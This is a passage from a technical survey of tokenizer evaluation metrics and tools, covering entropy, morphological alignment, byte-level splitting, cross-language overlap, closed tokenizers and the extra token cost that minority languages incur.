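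Bigram entropy measures how hard it is to guess a token from the one before it. Meister describes low values as a possible sign that a tokenizer splits a language too finely. The TokEval version takes the entropy of the tokens that follow *t*, divides it by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different tokens that follow *t*, and averages the result over the text. This division can hide excessive splitting. In தமிழ், the byte E0 comes before AE four times and before AF once, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. With only two different successors, the divisor is 1 and the score is also 0.72. A token with 1,000 equally likely successors has an entropy of about 10 bits, nearly fourteen times as high, but its score is 1, less than one and a half times as high.

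Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, compared token frequencies with Zipf's law, the regularity that the tenth most frequent word in a text occurs about a tenth as often as the most frequent one. If the logarithm of frequency is plotted against the logarithm of rank, the law gives a straight line with a slope of −1. They define four metrics:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
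| Cardinality | Number of different tokens that the text uses |
| Area under the curve | Area under the plot of log frequency against log rank |
| Slope | β₁ in the straight line β₀ + β₁*x* that best fits the plot |
| Power-law deviation | Mean distance of the points from that line, (1/*n*) Σ \|β₀ + β₁*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ\| |

The last metric measures how straight the plot is, but not whether its slope matches Zipf's law. Frequencies that fell twice as steeply as the law predicts would still score a perfect 0 if the line were straight. A weakness of cardinality, as Lotz and colleagues point out, is that maximising it would lead to a vocabulary of whole words.

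One study trained models on mostly English text with six existing tokenizers. The tokenizers' frequency plots were nearly identical for English and differed most for Russian and Chinese. The study then trained the models further on translation. Cardinality, area and deviation each correlated with translation errors about as strongly as the plain token count did (absolute rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.79). The test languages were Czech, German, Russian and Chinese, which all have plenty of text, so the result may not hold for low-resource languages.

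All of these metrics work on unannotated text, so they can be computed for any language with a digital corpus. Scores are harder to compare for a language outside FLORES+ because the standard test sentences have not been translated into it.

### Two tokenizers that raise Rényi efficiency and make models worse

*Two Counterexamples to Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (Cognetta, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tokenizer can score better on Rényi efficiency and still produce a worse model. Zouhar also co-wrote the paper that proposed the metric.

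The first construction, Duplication BPE, gives each of the *N* most frequent tokens *k* copies with the same spelling but different ID numbers. The tokenizer picks one of the copies at random each time the token occurs, so a token with share *p* becomes *k* tokens with share *p*/*k*. This adds *p* log₂ *k* bits to unigram entropy. It also raises Rényi entropy when α is above 1, because the token's contribution to the sum in the formula falls from *p*^α to *k*^(1−α) × *p*^α, and a smaller sum means a higher entropy. The text is unchanged, but the model has to learn each duplicated token *k* times.

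The team trained German-to-English translation models and scored them with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation (higher is better). In a vocabulary of 6,000 entries, using five copies of each of the 500 most frequent tokens raised efficiency from 0.444 to 0.598 but lowered BLEU from 33.94 to 30.57. With 4,000 entries and the same settings, the model failed to learn in all ten attempts. More copies always raise the entropy. Efficiency cannot exceed 1 and can fall if the copies enlarge a small vocabulary too quickly, but it rose in every configuration the team tested. The token count is the same with and without the copies, so it does not reflect the drop in translation quality.

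The second construction, Random-Drop BPE, always splits a selection of the most frequent tokens back into the parts BPE built them from. When 500 of the top 2,000 tokens were split, efficiency rose to 0.468 and BLEU fell to 33.46. In this case the problem does show in the token count, which rose from 24 to 29 tokens per line.

Nobody would build these tokenizers for practical use, and Cognetta and colleagues say that their results should not discourage people from using Rényi efficiency to choose between ordinary tokenizers. But duplicates can also arise by accident. Unicode can encode the Yoruba letter *ẹ* as a single character or as *e* followed by a combining dot. If a corpus mixes the two and the tokenizer does not unify them, the same words occur as different tokens, which raises entropy without benefiting the model.

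### Whether cuts follow the structure of words

Linguists call the meaningful parts of a word morphemes. The Turkish *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") consists of *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our) and *de* (in), so it has three boundaries between morphemes. To score a tokenizer, researchers compare its cuts with these boundaries:

precision = correct cuts / all cuts made

recall = correct cuts / all morpheme boundaries

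F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Tokens | Cuts | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ev / ler / imiz / de | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| evler / imizde | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| ev / lerim / izde | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| One token per letter | 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.46 |

The second tokenizer makes one cut, which is correct, but misses two boundaries. A tokenizer that makes each letter a token finds every boundary, because it cuts everywhere, and gets almost the same F1.

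The most widely used metric of this kind is MorphScore, which *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) extended from 22 languages to 70. Its words come from Universal Dependencies, which lists each word with its dictionary form. The longest string that the two forms share counts as the stem, and whatever comes before or after it counts as a prefix or suffix. For example, *launched* has the dictionary form *launch*, so it splits into *launch* + *ed*. The dataset excludes irregular words, words with only one morpheme, and languages left with fewer than 100 words.

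This method finds at most three parts in a word. For *evlerimizde*, whose dictionary form is *ev*, it gives *ev* + *lerimizde*, with one boundary instead of three. The cut *evler / imizde* would score 0 on precision and recall, while *ev / lerimizde* would score 1 on both. In languages that stack several suffixes, MorphScore therefore measures whether a tokenizer separates the stem, but not whether it separates the suffixes from each other.

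Arnett and colleagues scored the tokenizers of five model families: BLOOM, XGLM, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Llama 3. XGLM had the highest precision, 0.23, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for the others. Llama 2 had the highest recall, 0.56, probably because it splits words into so many pieces. In Tamil, Llama 2 had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10.

The scores also depend on whether frequent words count for more, and whether a word that stays whole counts as correctly cut or is left out of the calculation. According to the study's regression, average precision is about 0.27 if frequent words count for more and whole words count as correct, but 0.14 if whole words are left out. XGLM had the highest precision under every setting, while the order of the other four changed. The team made the second setting the default because it explained model performance slightly better, although it gives tokenizers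 no credit for storing common words whole.

They then compared the scores with published results for eleven models from these families on seven tasks. Better alignment went with slightly worse performance, but the relationship was very weak, with R² (the share of variation explained) at 0.024 for recall and 0.005 for precision. Over-cutting may partly explain the negative relationship for recall. A tokenizer that breaks a language into bytes finds every boundary, and this usually happens in languages for which its developers had little text. The precision result is harder to explain this way, since precision penalises extra cuts. The study does not rule out that morphological cuts help, especially as its reference segmentations are so coarse, but it gives no reason to choose a tokenizer by MorphScore alone.

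MorphScore has the narrowest language coverage of the metrics described here because it requires annotated words. Arnett and colleagues acknowledge that European languages are over-represented. MorphScore covers some minority languages of Europe and Russia, such as Breton, Welsh, Northern Sami, Upper Sorbian and Komi-Zyrian, but its only African languages are Afrikaans and Wolof, and it includes no indigenous language of the Americas or Australia. The amount of data also varies widely, from 31,281 words for German to 233 for Breton and 159 for Veps, a Finnic language of north-western Russia. With 159 words, a precision of about 0.15 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the five tokenizers' scores for Veps, which range from 0.12 to 0.19, are hard to tell apart.

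Even with annotation, the method would exclude some languages. Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese have few prefixes or suffixes to separate. Semitic languages often change the vowels inside a word, as in the Arabic *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kātib* ("writer"), so there is no single place to cut. The paper says that too few words remained for Amharic, Arabic and Hebrew, but its table lists Hebrew with 4,641 words. The method would also exclude many minority languages with similar grammar, such as Tigrinya.

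*TokCollate* (Variš, Stephen and Libovický, 2026) leaves MorphScore out of its toolkit because most of the roughly 200 languages it covers lack annotated words. For some languages it offers automatically segmented text, which covers more languages but adds segmentation errors to the score.

### Whether characters survive

A tokenizer that works on bytes can cut through the middle of a character. Meister defines several measures of this:

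character split rate = multi-byte characters spread over two or more tokens / all multi-byte characters

UTF-8 completeness = tokens that decode to whole characters / all tokens

boundary crossing rate = tokens that cover more than one character and leave at least one incomplete / all tokens

The first two characters of தமிழ், த and ம, are the bytes E0 AE A4 and E0 AE AE in UTF-8. If each byte is its own token, both characters are split, so the split rate is 100% and completeness is 0%, but no token crosses a character boundary. If one token instead covers the first five bytes and another covers the last, the split rate is 50%, because த is intact inside the first token. Completeness is still 0%, and one of the two tokens crosses a character boundary.

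Such crossing tokens arise because neighbouring characters in one script often start with the same bytes, and BPE merges whatever pair is frequent. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) reports an extreme case in Thai. BPE merged common characters with the two bytes that begin many Thai characters, which led to a series of similar merges. As a result, 42,831 tokens, about two-thirds of a vocabulary of 64,000, mixed whole and partial characters. Allowing merges only within a character or between complete characters eliminated these tokens and improved compression in almost every test.

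Basic Latin letters take one byte each, so they cannot split, but accented letters and letters from other scripts can. Besides Tamil, Tibetan and Bengali, the scripts with three bytes per character include Devanagari, Thai, Georgian, Ethiopic, Myanmar and Khmer, according to *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026). Smaller languages such as Bhojpuri (Devanagari), Tigrinya (Ethiopic) and Shan (Myanmar) also use these scripts. Meister adds that emoji and Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters split disproportionately often, so TokEval reports the split rate separately for characters of two, three and four bytes.

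A tokenizer that keeps every Unicode character whole can still split a grapheme, which is what a reader perceives as one letter. In Tamil and many other scripts of South and South-East Asia, a vowel sign attaches to the consonant before it, so a grapheme often consists of several characters. For example, தமிழ் has five characters but three graphemes: த, மி and ழ். *Type-Driven Tokenization for Brahmic Scripts* (2026) argues that a valid token in these scripts must begin with a consonant or an independent vowel, never with a dependent sign.

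Many tokenizers violate this rule before BPE starts. They divide the text into chunks with a fixed pattern, often one that groups consecutive letters, and no token can extend beyond its chunk. Unicode classes vowel signs as marks rather than letters, so the pattern divides தமிழ் into four chunks: தம, ி, ழ and ். The word then needs at least four tokens however large the vocabulary is, although the character split rate can be 0. A pattern that also accepted marks would keep the word in one chunk. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) calculated this minimum for 17 languages. For Tamil, it is 6.76 tokens per word with the letters-only pattern and 1.19 with one that includes marks. The letters-only pattern raised the minimum by a factor of 9.0 in Thai, 7.6 in Burmese and 3.0 in Hindi, but only 1.5 in Tibetan, probably because the dot between Tibetan syllables ends a chunk with either pattern.

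Round-trip fidelity covers a different fault, the loss of text. The researcher encodes a text, decodes the tokens and compares the result with the original. The exact-match rate is the share of texts that come back unchanged. The character error rate is

CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions needed to restore the original) / characters in the original

The character error rate (CER) can exceed 1 if the output is much longer than the original. If many texts fail to match but the CER is near zero, the cause is probably a small systematic change, such as a different encoding of accented letters. A high CER probably means a more basic fault, such as the tokenizer replacing unknown characters with a marker. Fidelity does not show how well a tokenizer fits a language, since a tokenizer that splits தமிழ் into fifteen single-byte tokens can still restore it perfectly.

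The byte and round-trip measures need only Unicode text, so they work for almost every language people write on a computer. Grapheme checks also need rules for each script. *grapheme-kit* (2026) finds that existing software only partly supports the scripts of India and its neighbours and mishandles several spelling patterns in Tamil and Sinhala. Support may be worse for smaller languages that use the same scripts with their own conventions.

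### What two languages share

A model can sometimes apply what it learned in one language to another, which matters most for languages with little text of their own. Shared tokens are one possible route. Vocabulary overlap is the proportion of tokens that two languages have in common. If *A* and *B* are the sets of entries that occur in texts in the two languages, one way to write it is

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

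This treats a token that occurs once like one that occurs in every sentence. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares frequencies instead. If *p* and *q* are the token shares in the two languages and *m* is their average,

JSD = ½ Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ (*p*(*t*) / *m*(*t*)) + ½ Σ *q*(*t*) log₂ (*q*(*t*) / *m*(*t*))

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 if each token makes up the same share of the text in both languages, and 1 if the languages have no tokens in common. If each language uses two tokens and they share one, the overlap is 1/3, because one of the three distinct tokens is shared. When the shared token makes up half of each text, JSD is 0.5. When it makes up 2% of each, the overlap is still 1/3 but JSD is 0.98.

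Limisiewicz and colleagues trained small models on 6 and then 20 languages and found that vocabulary overlap between languages helped the models recognise names and do sentence-level tasks, but made them worse at labelling parts of speech and grammatical relations.

Both metrics also fail when related languages use different scripts. Hindi and Urdu are closely related and models transfer well between them, but their scripts share no letters and the JSD between them is high. In *Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2025) proposed token alignability, which is based on matching tokens that translate one another. They trained a statistical alignment program, eflomal, on up to 300,000 sentence pairs per language pair and ran it on the parallel sentences of FLORES-200. The first measure is the share of tokens in one language that match exactly one token in the other.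 The second, the eflomal score, reflects the probability the program assigns to the matches, and a lower score is better. Variš and colleagues describe a higher eflomal score as better, so readers need to check the direction before comparing the two papers' results.

For models with BPE tokenizers, Hämmerl and colleagues compared these metrics with how well part-of-speech tagging transferred between languages in different scripts. The absolute rank correlation was 0.46 for the eflomal score and 0.08 for JSD. But JSD did better on a sentence-level task with the same tokenizer, and the share of one-to-one matches was a weak predictor throughout. These were small models that encode text rather than generate it. Among three larger generative models, the eflomal score tracked how similar the models' internal representations were better than JSD did in Mistral, but worse in Aya 23 and Llama 3.

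Overlap and JSD require only text in both languages, preferably on the same subjects, since shared names and numbers otherwise distort the scores. Alignability requires parallel sentences, and the version Hämmerl and colleagues used requires a large training set as well as a test set. Variš and colleagues approximate it faster from how often tokens occur together in matching sentences, but this also requires parallel text. A minority language missing from FLORES+ can therefore have a JSD with its larger neighbour but usually no alignability score, even though alignability is the measure required if the neighbour uses another script.

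## Which tools compute these metrics, and for which languages?

Researchers have released open software for most of these metrics. The programs differ mainly in their input. Qtok reads a tokenizer's vocabulary without running the tokenizer on text. TokLens runs tokenizers on Wikipedia articles. TokCollate reads text that another program has already tokenized. TokEval accepts either a tokenizer or tokenized text and computes the widest set of metrics.

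### Qtok: what the vocabulary contains

*Qtok* (Chelombitko, Safronov and Komissarov, 2024) began with the 145 models listed in September 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers. It kept the 58 models made for ordinary text whose developers had put the tokenizer in an official repository in the format of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It treated two tokenizers as identical if their vocabularies differed only in control tokens, which are reserved markers such as the one for the end of a text. By this definition the 58 models had only 13 distinct tokenizers, though the group sizes in the paper add up to 60, so there is a small counting error somewhere. Mistral's tokenizer was used by 14 models and Qwen's by 8, because developers often adapt an existing model and keep its tokenizer. If one of these vocabularies covers a language badly,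 every model that uses it has the same problem.

Chelombitko and colleagues merged the 13 vocabularies into a single list of about 438,000 different tokens. The tokenizers mark the space before a word in different ways and write raw bytes in two notations, so Qtok first converts them all to one form. It then applies a series of filters, and each token goes into the first class that fits:

1. Control tokens, from a closed list.
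2. Single byte values.
3. Single characters.
4. Tokens with stray bytes at the edge that do not form a valid character.
5. Pieces of program code, such as brackets and equals signs.
6. Everything else, divided by whether the token starts with a space.

The result is twelve classes, shown here with their share of three vocabularies in percent.

| Class | Contents | Merged list | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
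| Control tokens | Reserved markers | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Pure Unicode | Single byte values | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Char alpha | Single letters | 4.38 | 2.80 | 6.14 |
| Spaced alpha | Letters after a space: words or word beginnings | 44.97 | 43.23 | 48.23 |
| Inner alpha | Letters without a space: middles and ends of words | 38.55 | 30.47 | 40.19 |
| Char other | Single symbols that are not letters | 0.93 | 0.16 | 1.50 |
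| Spaced other | Other symbols after a space | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Inner other | Other symbols without a space | 7.05 | 18.04 | 2.62 |
| Unicode flanks | Tokens with stray bytes at the edge | 1.35 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Char errors | Single characters that Qtok cannot parse | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Spaced errors | The same, in longer tokens after a space | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Inner errors | The same, in longer tokens without a space | 0.81 | 2.27 | 0.11 |

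Six of the 13 tokenizers have exactly 256 entries in Qtok's byte class, and the others have between 170 and 255. Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that the missing entries were too rare in the training text. But a one-byte letter such as *a* is both a byte and a letter, and Qtok puts it in only one class, so a count below 256 does not prove that a tokenizer cannot encode some texts.

The number of tokens in each of the three error classes can help trace where a vocabulary came from. DBRX and Qwen come from different companies but have identical counts (35, 640 and 2,847), which suggests that their vocabularies share an origin.

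Qtok assigns tokens to languages in two steps. It first finds the script by taking the first word of each character's Unicode name, so *A* (LATIN CAPITAL LETTER A) counts as Latin. According to the paper, the name must also contain LETTER. Taken literally, this rule would exclude Chinese characters, Korean syllables and Ethiopic, but the published results include Chinese and Korean, so the program evidently doesn't apply it strictly.

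In the second step, langid.py, a program that guesses the language of a text, ranks the languages that use that script. Short strings occur in many languages, so Qtok keeps more candidates for shorter tokens: five languages for a token of one character, four for two characters, three for three or four characters, two for five characters, and one for six or more. The Turkish ending *ler* counts towards three languages and *lerimiz* towards one. Chelombitko and colleagues chose these numbers by observation and call the method a partial solution.

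Qtok works worst for minority languages. Its language detector is least reliable on short strings and on languages with little text. The detector also uses two-letter language codes, which fewer than 200 languages have. Upper Sorbian, Veps and Shan have none, so Qtok can assign an Upper Sorbian token only to another language, such as Czech or Polish. Outside the Latin and Cyrillic scripts, Qtok gives no breakdown by language. Its figure for Devanagari, for example, combines Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and Bhojpuri.

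The script figures are more dependable. Words and word parts in Latin letters make up 59% of the merged list and 92% of the vocabulary of Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates. Chelombitko and colleagues suggest that a focus on Arabic may explain Falcon's low number of symbols, but their table shows no Arabic share in its vocabulary. Besides Latin, only Cyrillic, Greek, Arabic, Hebrew, Thai, Korean and Chinese characters exceed 1% of any vocabulary in any one position (single character, after a space, or inside a word), which leaves out Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil and Ethiopic. Chelombitko and colleagues estimate that 5,000 words for each of 200 to 300 languages would require up to 1.5 million entries, about six times the size of Gemma's vocabulary.

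### TokLens: what text costs

With one command, Chiu's TokLens downloads Wikipedia articles in the chosen languages, tokenizes them with any tokenizer hosted on Hugging Face, and reports fertility, STRR and four other metrics based on token counts. Chiu's published results cover 24 models, but five are sizes of Qwen2.5 that share a tokenizer, and the table of English results lists only 19 distinct tokenizers.

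The 15 languages are English, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Hindi, German, Turkish, Korean, Thai, Russian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Each is an official language of at least one country, and none is low-resource. Researchers can run the program on smaller languages if they have a Wikipedia edition or their own text to use, but some small editions consist largely of short or machine-made articles. The earlier cautions about the program's word counts and parity ratio also apply to these smaller languages.

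Chiu compared Qtok and TokLens on 16 publicly downloadable tokenizers. For each language, Chiu ranked the tokenizers by the share of vocabulary that Qtok assigns to the language, and again by a TokLens metric.

| Language | TokLens metric | Rank correlation with Qtok's share |
|---|---|---|
| French | STRR | +0.78 |
| Turkish | STRR | +0.75 |
| Portuguese | STRR | +0.74 |
| Russian | STRR | +0.68 |
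| Russian | Fertility | −0.83 |
| Spanish | STRR | +0.46 (not significant) |
| German | STRR | +0.02 |
| English | STRR | −0.02 |

The tools agree well on French, Turkish, Portuguese and Russian, where tokenizers with a larger share of their vocabulary in the language also keep more words whole and use fewer tokens per word. They do not agree at all on English and German. Chiu attributes this to nearly every tokenizer having at least 9% of its vocabulary in each of these two languages, so that the remaining differences in STRR come from elsewhere, such as the order of merges. This is plausible for English, but the high German share in vocabularies trained mostly on English text may partly reflect langid.py errors.

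The significance levels are probably too optimistic, because the 16 likely include Qwen2.5's five sizes, which all use the same tokenizer. Chiu also describes French, Portuguese and Turkish as low-resource, which they are not, so the comparison does not show whether the tools agree on a minority language. Vocabulary share could be informative for minority languages, since their coverage varies so much between tokenizers, but Qtok's language labels are also weakest for those languages.

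### Why a vocabulary share does not give the cost

Chinese illustrates the difference between the two kinds of measurement. Qtok reports the share of each vocabulary's entries that consist of one or more Chinese characters. Multiplying that share by the vocabulary size gives the approximate number of such entries, which can be compared with TokLens's figures for Chinese Wikipedia.

| Tokenizer | Share of vocabulary | Entries (approx.) | Characters per token |
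|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 33% | 21,000 | 1.7 |
| Qwen | 17% | 25,000 | 1.7 |
| Gemma | 7.5% | 19,000 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 | 2.8% | 3,600 | 1.5 |
| Falcon | 2.2% | 1,400 | 1.0 |

A language's share of the vocabulary is hard to compare between vocabularies of different sizes. Chinese has more than four times as large a share of Yi's vocabulary as of Gemma's, but the two encode Chinese text equally well because Gemma's vocabulary is four times the size. The number of Chinese entries is also only a rough guide to how well a tokenizer encodes Chinese. Llama 3 has less than a fifth of Gemma's Chinese entries and still gets 1.5 characters per token, since a few thousand frequent characters and words make up most of any text. Further entries cover rarer words and save fewer and fewer tokens.

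A researcher auditing a tokenizer for a minority language needs to both inspect its vocabulary and run it on a corpus, as Chiu also advises. Inspecting the vocabulary shows which tokens the developers stored, but not how often text falls back to single bytes. Running the tokenizer on a corpus measures this, along with the number of tokens the text needs, but misses entries that the text never uses. These include tokens that hardly occur in the model's training data, which Chelombitko and colleagues describe as a security risk.

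### TokCollate and TokEval

TokCollate, by Variš and colleagues, scores text that has already been tokenized, so it works with a tokenizer in any format as long as its output can be saved. The user supplies a list of metrics and a folder for each tokenizer, containing one file of tokenized text per language. The program writes a table of scores for each metric. A web page shows the scores in sortable tables or in scatter plots of one metric against another, and can also show the tokenized sentences side by side.

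Its main advantage for small languages is the information it attaches to each of about 200 languages. Users can filter results by:

- script
- language family (22 groups, from Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages)
- continent and number of speakers
- the six resource classes of Joshi and colleagues
- type of grammar
- amount of text in FineWeb2, a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl

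Some of these labels are rough because the team matched some language names to the resource classes by hand and took the grammar types from Wikipedia descriptions. The coverage comes from FLORES+, so adding a language outside it requires new text and a new entry in the language file.

Variš and colleagues demonstrated the filters on agglutinative languages and seven tokenizers, and concluded that the writing system matters more for the token premium than the resource class does. However, their evidence was bytes per token, which leaves out the byte premium. They report that Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 average 4 to 5 bytes per token in Tamil, compared with about 3.5 for Llama 4 in agglutinative languages with Latin letters. They estimate that a Tamil letter as readers see it takes about 6 bytes, so the average Tamil token is less than one letter long.

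TokEval, by Meister, accepts Hugging Face tokenizers, those in the SentencePiece format, two experimental types and already tokenized text. Users can register further types. They supply text with a language label for each passage, and the program reports every metric by language. Besides the metrics covered above, it tests whether a tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the right and whether its token boundaries follow the structure of code in 15 programming languages. Variš and colleagues describe TokEval as limited to Hugging Face tokenizers and to languages with annotated words, but this does not match Meister's 2026 account, in which only MorphScore needs annotated words.

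TokEval also runs sixteen integrity checks on each tokenizer and combines them into one verdict of pass, warn or fail. Meister names five of them:

- byte coverage, which settles the question that Qtok's byte class leaves open
- combining marks, such as the vowel signs of Tamil
- digits
- round-trip fidelity
- vocabulary reachability, meaning whether the tokenizer can ever produce each of its entries

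These checks find construction faults and do not grade how well a vocabulary covers a language.

Meister's experiments measured the intrinsic metrics in 31 languages with eleven writing systems, including Devanagari, Bengali and Tamil. The program can also process Ethiopic, Tibetan, Khmer, Myanmar and Georgian script, but Meister's results contain no reference values for them.

### Three narrower tools

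Gubler's *Introducing tokka-bench* tests seven tokenizers on 100 natural languages and 20 programming languages. The program encodes 2 megabytes of text per language and separately samples 10,000 entries from each vocabulary. It counts words in languages with spaces, characters in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and syllables in Tibetan, so its fertility figures for Thai and English are in different units. Gubler recommends comparing tokenizers within a single language because equal numbers of bytes hold different amounts of content in different languages. The vocabulary sample is too small for rare scripts, since a script with 0.1% of the entries will have about ten in the sample, give or take three.

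TkTkT (Thomas Bauwens, 2025) is mainly a library of tokenizer implementations for people who build their own. According to Variš and colleagues, its evaluation part covers fertility, morpheme boundaries, Rényi efficiency and pairwise comparisons between tokenizers. It also measures token variety within a sliding window, which, unlike vocabulary utilisation, does not depend on text length.

The Byte Premium Tool, which Catherine Arnett and two colleagues released in 2024, estimates the byte premium of one language over another without using a tokenizer. Users can look up one of 1,155 language pairs, supply parallel text, or have the program predict the premium from text in a single language. Only the prediction works for a language that has no translations and is not in the database, and it is a regression estimate, not a measurement.

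| Tool | Reads | Reports | Languages | Does not detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qtok | Vocabulary file | Twelve token classes, shares by script and language | All scripts; single languages only in Latin and Cyrillic | How often text uses each token |
| TokLens | Tokenizer and Wikipedia text | Six metrics from token counts | 15 tested, others with suitable text | Unused entries; words in scripts without spaces |
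| TokCollate | Tokenized text | Count, frequency and cross-language metrics, with filters | About 200 | Unused entries; languages outside FLORES+ |
| TokEval | Tokenizer or tokenized text, with labelled passages | Widest set of metrics, sixteen checks | 31 tested, others with suitable text; 70 for MorphScore | Morpheme cuts in languages without annotated words |
| tokka-bench | Tokenizer, 2 MB of text per language | Four text metrics, vocabulary sample | 100 | Small shares of rare scripts |
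| TkTkT | Tokenizer and text | Fertility, morpheme cuts, token variety | Depends on the text supplied | Depends on the text supplied |
| Byte Premium Tool | Language pair or text | Ratio of bytes | 1,155 pairs stored, others by estimate | Anything about the tokenizer |

### Closed tokenizers

All of these tools except the Byte Premium Tool need the tokenizer or its output. Chelombitko and colleagues listed 145 models, 52 of them proprietary, and counted none of those 52 as open. They also ran Qtok on unofficial copies of the tokenizers for GPT-4o, Grok and an early Claude. They reported no statistically significant deviations from the others, but warn that such copies are unreliable.

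The count of zero was partly due to format. OpenAI had already published its tokenizers in its open-source software tiktoken, which OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) describes, but Qtok doesn't read that format. Gubler likewise lists Claude, Gemini and every OpenAI model from GPT-4o on as having closed tokenizers, but that description now fits only Claude well.

**OpenAI.** The tiktoken package includes GPT-4o's vocabulary, which has 200,019 entries according to a University of New Mexico teaching page. Jain (2026) released a new version of the package in August 2026. *tiktoken-rs*, a community version for the Rust programming language, lists the same vocabulary for the GPT-5 series, the latest models in its table. Researchers can convert the vocabulary for Qtok or use it to tokenize any text.

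**Google.** According to *gemini-tokenizer*, a community version of Google's own software, Gemini models up to a preview of Gemini 3 Pro use the 262,144-entry tokenizer of the open model Gemma 3. For the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, an example in Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* returns the ID number of every token in a prompt. These IDs are enough to compute all count and frequency metrics, and TokCollate can process them as tokenized text.

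Anthropic's token counting service returns only the total number of tokens in a message (*Token counting is in beta*). Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, reports that when Anthropic changed the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7, it said the same text could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. To find where a minority language falls in that range, outsiders have to send the same text to the old and new models and compare the totals.

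A total token count is enough to calculate fertility, the token premium and the Gini coefficient, but the service's count includes a fixed number of tokens that frame each message. For Opus 4.7 the frame is 11 tokens, judging by the examples in *ctok*, an unofficial program that reproduces Claude's counts offline. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, the premium is 3.0, but the service would count 31 and 71, which gives 2.3. Researchers therefore need to subtract the frame or send long texts so that the frame matters less. With the frame subtracted, they can also estimate STRR by sending words one at a time.

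Token totals do not show where a tokenizer splits the text, so they are not enough to compute MorphScore, the character split rate, entropy, vocabulary overlap or anything Qtok measures. Outsiders have tried to recover this information. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr asked Claude 3 to repeat a text and watched the reply arrive over the network one token at a time. The ctok project instead inferred a vocabulary from millions of recorded token counts, and its program covers models from Claude 3 to Claude Fable 5.

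ctok matched Anthropic's token counts for the Opus 4.7 tokenizer on all 962,054 texts of a collection in 350 languages and on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 501 languages. However, its developers had used those same texts to build the vocabulary. The texts they held back were programming code, so its accuracy on new text in a minority language is unknown. ctok can also show how a text splits into tokens, but other splits can fit the same count, and Anthropic's tokenizer may use one of those.

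Even when a tokenizer is open, its developers almost never publish the text they trained it on. Chelombitko and colleagues found no published training data for any of the 13 tokenizers. If a vocabulary has few Amharic entries, the corpus may have contained little Amharic or the training method may have discarded it, and none of these tools can show which.

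## How large is the extra token cost of minority languages, and what causes it?

Most of the minority languages that researchers have measured need about 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens as English for the same content, even with recent tokenizers. A few, mostly languages whose scripts have little web text, need 5 to 14 times as many. This ratio, called the token premium, can vary widely for a single language depending on the tokenizer, the text and the counting method.

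### The first measurements

In a large comparison published in 2023, Petrov and colleagues ran GPT-4's tokenizer, which ChatGPT also used then, on FLORES-200. Portuguese needed 1.48 times as many tokens as English, Italian 1.64, Arabic 3.04 and Shan 15.05. Tokenizers built for many languages came closer to parity, but all five in the comparison needed more than 2.5 times as many tokens for some languages as for English. MuRIL, a model for 16 Indian languages and English, still encoded English in the fewest tokens, although none of its other languages needed more than 1.75 times as many.

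*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects on users in 22 languages. Telugu and Georgian took up to five times as many tokens as English. Summarising news articles with ChatGPT cost up to four times as much in Telugu and Amharic, counting both the prompt and the answer. For most test articles in these two languages, ChatGPT's context window, then 4,096 tokens, had no room for even one worked example, though such examples improved the results in most other languages.

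### Audits from 2025 and 2026

*Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (Teklehaymanot and Nejdl, 2025) covers over 200 languages, but only with GPT-4's tokenizer. The 2026 audits test newer tokenizers on narrower groups of languages. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) covers French and the regional languages of France, *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) covers the languages of India, and *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) covers African languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) tests programming help in five languages, and *Inherited Weights* compares 31 languages from several continents. All six studies use English as the baseline.

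| Audit | Text | Tokenizers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teklehaymanot and Nejdl | FLORES-200, 1,012 sentences | GPT-4 | 50 tokens per sentence in Latin script, 357 in Myanmar script |
| Serval | 1,997 news sentences; Universal Declaration of Human Rights for regional languages | Seven, including Claude's | French 1.31 to 1.58; regional and overseas languages about 1.6 to 3.3 |
| Arimbur and colleagues | FLORES-200, 2,009 sentences | Nine | With GPT-4o: Hindi 1.57, Odia 5.01, Santali 13.72 |
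| Roy and colleagues | 120 texts on Python errors | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B | With GPT-4o: Arabic 1.44, Bengali 1.56, Yoruba 2.37 |
| Somide | FLORES-200+ | Eleven | With GPT-5: Hausa 1.35, Amharic 7.36, N'Ko 8.92, all per word |
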